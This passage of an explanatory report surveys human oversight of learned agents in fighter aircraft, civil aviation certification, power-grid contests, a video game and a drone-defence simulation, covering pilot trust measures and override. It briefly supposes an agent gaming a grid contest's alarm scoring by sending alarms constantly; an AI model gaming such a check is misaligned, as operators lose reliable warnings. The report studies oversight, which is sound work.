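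AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the safety pilots could switch the agent off but never had to during the dogfights. Their not having to doesn't show that they could have done so in time. Officials said the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart, less than the 1.5 seconds an attentive operator might need to respond.

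Automatic limits are therefore important here. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a runtime-assurance system on the X-62A passed all 14 of its tests in September 2024, even when pilots tried to break its limits. But people were flying the aircraft in those tests, and a learned agent might push against the limits in ways a test pilot would not.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a test pilot, noted that the X-62A tests did not include real-world sensors or uncooperative opponents and covered only air-to-air missions. In 2026 the aircraft used data from an infrared sensor to make 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Those flights addressed the lack of real-world sensors, at least for one kind of sensor, but not the other two limitations.

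#### The 2026 F-16 and Gripen flights

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown an F-16 from the standard fleet, fitted with a kit that automates its flight controls and sensors. The pilot stays in the cockpit, supervises the agent, and can switch between human and AI control.

DARPA did not say whether reinforcement learning trained this agent, how many flights it made or how often pilots took back control. The announcement therefore shows that the kit works on a standard aircraft, but gives little evidence of how good the agent is. James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat.

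Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes close-range mock dogfights flown by AI as routine, but they are routine only in testing, not in military service. The next stage involves several aircraft fighting beyond visual range.

In 2025 the Swedish company Saab flew its Gripen E fighter with Centaur, an agent made by the defence company Helsing, to test it for combat beyond visual range. Centaur controlled the aircraft's manoeuvres and told the pilot when to fire. Some flights were against human-piloted fighters, according to SlashGear's *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight*, which credits the agent to Saab rather than Helsing.

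In November 2026 Saab announced flights with agents it had developed itself. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that the agents learned over millions of simulated flight hours, while their actions were continuously evaluated against set objectives. This sounds like reinforcement learning, though Saab mentions only "various AI techniques". The company gave no results and did not explain how a pilot would override the agent.

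### Measuring a pilot's trust

A pilot can't fill in a questionnaire during a dogfight, so ACE researchers looked for signs of trust that they could measure in flight. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, had nine pilots fly nine combat scenarios in a real aircraft. Each pilot managed a mission while monitoring an agent that controlled the aircraft. The researchers recorded three possible signs of trust:

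- whether the pilot switched the agent off,
- how much the pilot looked away from the mission to check on it,
- how hard the pilot was working mentally.

They checked these against the pilots' own ratings. But none of the three alone shows whether trust is well placed. A pilot who switches off an agent that is about to crash has judged it correctly, and one who rarely checks may be confident or too busy. Highland and colleagues left it to later work to classify the measurements as showing appropriate trust, too much or too little.

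Doing so requires two more numbers, the agent's real ability and the pilot's. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, uses definitions by Okamura and Yamada, whose occasional trust alerts came up earlier:

$$\text{too much trust: } P_{\text{trust}}>P_{\text{man}}>P_{\text{auto}}$$

$$\text{too little trust: } P_{\text{trust}}<P_{\text{man}}<P_{\text{auto}}$$

$P_{\text{auto}}$ is the agent's chance of success, $P_{\text{trust}}$ is what the pilot believes that chance to be, and $P_{\text{man}}$ is the pilot's own chance of success. Suppose a pilot would win 60% of fights of a certain kind and believes the agent would win 80%. If the agent would win only 50%, the pilot trusts it too much. If it would win 90%, the pilot underrates it by ten percentage points, but this triggers no warning under the formulas because the pilot still makes the right choice.

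$P_{\text{auto}}$ is hard to estimate during a fight. Taylor proposes a separate assessor that uses the agent's past performance in similar situations, but this won't help much in new ones.

#### Showing the pilot what the agent expects

Taylor's team also built a display for a virtual-reality cockpit. It showed whether the agent classed its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, along with an estimate of its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. A third cue warned of sharp manoeuvres, so the pilot could prepare for the force of a turn.

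Pilots found the first indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. The chance of winning was difficult to calculate and would be useful only if reliable. The manoeuvre warning was not fully working in time for the evaluation.

The agents also reassessed the fight several times a second, faster than a pilot could follow. The designers found they had to slow the display down, as the makers of the talking kitchen agent did with its messages.

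SoarTech, which led this work, said its next step was to compare how much pilots trusted the agents with what the agents could actually do, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021).

In a later experiment partly funded by ACE, described in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between monitoring the agent and other tasks. With it, pilots did better at their tasks, trusted the agent more and had a lower mental workload, which shows that the system can help them manage their attention. The manoeuvres were real, but the agent's control of the aircraft was simulated, so the experiment doesn't show that the system would help pilots catch a real agent's mistakes.

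### What airmen would have to learn

Even with good measurements of trust, a pilot needs to know what to do when an agent behaves oddly. Greg Search, the first US Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (an uncrewed aircraft designed to fly alongside crewed ones), faced this problem on the agent software's first live flight in one. The agent only had to hold a set height and speed inside an area on a map. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered the aircraft onto a preplanned heading.

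In Search (2026), in *A Rulebook for Surprises*, he argues that Air Force manuals prepare people badly for such moments. They treat unexpected behaviour as a fault, but an agent may do something that is both unexpected and right. Search wants a manual for supervising agents in general, whatever aircraft they fly. It would:

1. rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent, since an agent may fly a difficult mission easily but struggle when its patrol area changes shape,
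2. use simulations to estimate how reliable the agent is at each task,
3. take account of how much attention the operator can spare.

Because of the third point, there is no fixed number of drones that one person can control. Search puts the number at one for landing an aircraft with a joystick and potentially in the hundreds for patrolling fixed areas. Someone flying a fighter at top speed may have time to give a command only once every five minutes.

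Search's approach makes sense when there is time to judge a surprise. His example supports a more cautious rule for emergencies, because he overrode the agent immediately to avoid a possible collision, with an expert on call to advise him. It would be dangerous to teach operators to tolerate surprises before they can tell good ones from bad. Estimates from simulation would help only if they held up in real flights, where the X-62A's agents had already behaved somewhat differently than in simulation.

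Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, also called for preparation, saying that people "have to accumulate a basis for trust over time" through simulations and exercises (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). A RAND report that treats AI as a matter of military readiness proposes short certificates that airmen could build up over time (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*). *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) adds that leaders and operators will need new doctrine and permissions as well as training.

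People agree less about how much to hand over to AI. Kendall's advice is the title of Stassis (2026), *'Let the AI do it'*. Two months earlier, Vice President JD Vance had warned Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI, according to *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making* (Stassis, 2026).

In *‘It’s not science fiction’*, Barrett (2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, expects people to start "in the loop" and eventually move outside it. Hiatt argues that operators need to trust their systems when they have only seconds to respond. A short deadline is a good reason to automate a response, but it does not make the response more reliable. Hiatt's company also sells such systems. The loose wording of Directive 3000.09 leaves room for this disagreement.

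### Civil aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out what a company should show before it gets approval. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning sorts systems by how they divide work and authority with people.

| Level | What the system does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B: assistance | Helps the person choose, for example by suggesting options | Full |
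| 2A: cooperation | Carries out decisions and actions that the person directs | Full |
| 2B: collaboration | Makes decisions and acts under supervision, toward a shared goal | Partial |
| 3A: advanced automation | Acts by itself, but a person can override it | Limited |
| 3B: advanced automation | Acts by itself, with no override | None |

At every level, the applicant must define the users, their tasks and the conditions in which the system will work. The applicant must also assess safety, test the trained model and monitor whether the system has left those conditions. A level 1B assistant must also give explanations that its user can understand in the time available.

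In cooperation (level 2A), the division of tasks is fixed in advance, and the applicant must show that the person can follow what the system is doing and step in. Collaboration (level 2B) also requires the system and the person to share an understanding of the situation and to be able to change who does what as it develops. The system should be able to propose a better solution, give reasons for it, and help when the person makes a poor decision under time pressure.

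These demands resemble Klein's ten challenges, which include negotiating goals and directing attention. None of the kitchen agents could meet them all. One that adapts to its partner can change who carries the onions, but it can't argue for a different plan.

The guidance does not yet provide a way to approve most of the agents described here. It covers levels 1 and 2, mainly for models that learn from fixed data, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It also requires training to end before approval, which rules out an agent that keeps learning from its pilot. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness for comment in November 2025.

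### Power grids

A grid operator has more time to act than a fighter pilot, but mistakes can cut power to whole regions. If a power line carries too much current, protective equipment disconnects it and its load moves to other lines, which may then fail too. Operators can relieve a line cheaply by changing how equipment is connected inside a substation, which redirects the current.

If a substation has ten connections and each can go to either of two conducting bars, there are $2^{9}$, or 512, different arrangements, since swapping the two bars changes nothing. Several substations together have more combinations than a person can consider.

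RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid, started the Learning to Run a Power Network contests to find out whether agents could help run a grid. In the simulated grid, each step represents five minutes. An agent can reconnect lines, rearrange substations or change how much power stations produce, and it fails if the grid collapses. Successful entrants often combined learning with search, using a neural network to pick promising actions and a conventional simulator to check what each would do. A human operator can also use the simulator to test a recommendation before accepting it.

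#### Raising an alarm

The early contests scored agents that ran the grid alone. The 2021 contest, "Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust", assumed that operators would stay in charge. Agents had to raise an alarm in advance when they were unsure that their actions would keep the grid safe, and indicate where on the grid they expected trouble.

An agent could game this by sending alarms constantly, so the organisers gave it a limited budget of the operator's attention. In simplified form, the budget $b$ changes at each step as follows:

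$$b_{t+1}=\min(b_{\max},\,b_t+\mu)-c\,k_t$$

Here $k_t$ is 1 if the agent sends an alarm and 0 otherwise, $c$ is how much of the attention budget an alarm uses, and $\mu$ is how much the budget recovers per step. The agent can send an alarm only if enough of the budget is left. If an alarm uses 1 unit and the budget recovers by 1 unit every eight hours, the agent can send about three alarms a day over the long run. It therefore has to save alarms for serious trouble and send them early enough for someone to act.

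This penalizes interruptions, as Seo's household agent did. But the contest represented the operator only as a budget, and no person responded to the alarms. The results can therefore show whether agents predict their own failures, but not whether a person who gets the alarm would understand the problem and fix it. That person's skills may also have faded, as Bainbridge warned.

AI4REALNET, a European research project that began in 2023, studies with network operators how AI can assist the people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. The project considers three arrangements: an AI assistant that recommends actions to a person who decides, a person and an AI that learn from each other, and an AI that acts by itself under human supervision. In one power-grid case, an assistant suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines. In another, the project studies how to move such an assistant from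 simulation to real operations.

Having the agent recommend actions is a sensible first use because a bad suggestion does no damage unless someone accepts it. Trust is still a problem because a busy operator may accept suggestions without checking them. Before using the agent routinely, an operator would need evidence of how it performs on the real grid as well as in the simulator, including during rare failures that a short trial is unlikely to contain.

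### Commercial games

Mistakes in a video game do little harm, so developers can release agents after much less testing than aircraft or power grids require. But winning may not be what the human player wants most. An agent can win a match by taking every kill and leaving its teammate with nothing to do.

Gao's group, which had trained *Honor of Kings* agents to exchange map signals with people, addressed this in work published in 2024. They defined a set of goals that players care about, such as taking part in team fights and playing well individually, and trained agents to help people achieve them. The method, reinforcement learning from human gain, has two stages:

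1. Estimate how much the person would achieve from each situation with agents trained mainly to win. Call this $V_H(s)$.
2. Train the agents further, rewarding them when the person achieves more than that.

If $G_H$ is what the person goes on to achieve, the gain is

$$\Delta_H=G_H-V_H(s)$$

The baseline matters because a good player achieves a lot without help. Suppose a player would normally score 6 on these goals from a certain point in a match. If they score 8 with the new agent, it gets credit for 2. If a stronger player would have scored 8 anyway, the agent gets no credit. A reward equal to the player's score would give the agent 8 in both cases.

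The agents still have to care about winning, so training combines the two aims:

$$A(s,a)+\alpha A_H(s,a)$$

$A$ measures how much better than usual an action is for the agent's original reward, $A_H$ measures the same for human gain, and $\alpha$ is the weight on $A_H$. Suppose finishing off an opponent is worth 2 under the original reward, while leaving the opponent to the human is worth 1 but adds 0.5 to human gain. The agent then leaves the kill to the human only if $\alpha$ is above 2.

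Human players achieved more of their goals with these agents and preferred them, but the agents won somewhat less often than agents trained to win. That trade-off is reasonable in a casual game but might not be in a ranked match, where many players would rather win. Players can't change $\alpha$ to suit the match, and they can't override the agents. They can only send signals or play differently.

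The designer also has to choose the goals. An agent could raise a player's individual score by feeding them easy kills, which some players would enjoy and others would find patronising. Asking players is a useful way to check the choice of goals, because the method is partly meant to satisfy their preferences.

These tests were trials, but Tencent, which publishes the game, had already let the public play against related agents in special modes in 2020. Because those agents were opponents, they did not have to be good partners.

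### The airport drone simulation

In the airport simulator built by Islam and colleagues, a person works with several learning agents. Each of the five defending drones chooses only which way to turn. It earns a point when the team stops the enemy drone, loses one when the enemy reaches the airport's restricted area, and gets small rewards for closing in.

Three kinds of defender worked separately in a simple scenario and in one where the enemy's route was less predictable:

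| Who controlled the drones | Simple scenario | Harder scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 60% | 53% |
| People | about 62% | 64% |
| Trained agents | about 90% | about 80% |

(The figures are the share of games that the defenders won.)

Eleven people took part in both halves of another study, which used the harder scenario. In the first half, they controlled all five drones for 30 to 40 games by setting points on a map for the drones to fly to. In the second, they watched trained agents for another 30 to 40 games and stepped in when they saw a mistake.

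Agents that learned from 500 of these corrected games passed 80% success after about 1,000 training games, several times sooner than agents that learned without help, and their final success rate was about ten percentage points higher. Corrections also worked better than 500 recordings of people flying the drones themselves, probably because the corrected games covered more varied situations. In those games, the drones visited both the places people usually went and the places agents usually went.

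These scores come from agents that flew without a person after learning from corrections. They are good evidence that human advice during training helps. The evidence that mixed teams did better during the games is weaker, because it comes from participants' ratings of their own performance.

Besides lower mental effort, participants reported less time pressure (p = .043) and frustration (p = .0014) when correcting agents than when flying the drones themselves. Practice could explain some of these differences, since everyone flew the drones first and most had never controlled one before.

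Time pressure was also mild. The enemy started about 1,000 metres away and flew at no more than 10 metres a second, so the defenders had at least 100 seconds, and the interface had a pause button. There was only one attacker, and communication was perfect. If several attackers arrived at once, the operator might have to leave some drones unsupervised, and Search's question of how much attention each drone needs would matter much more.
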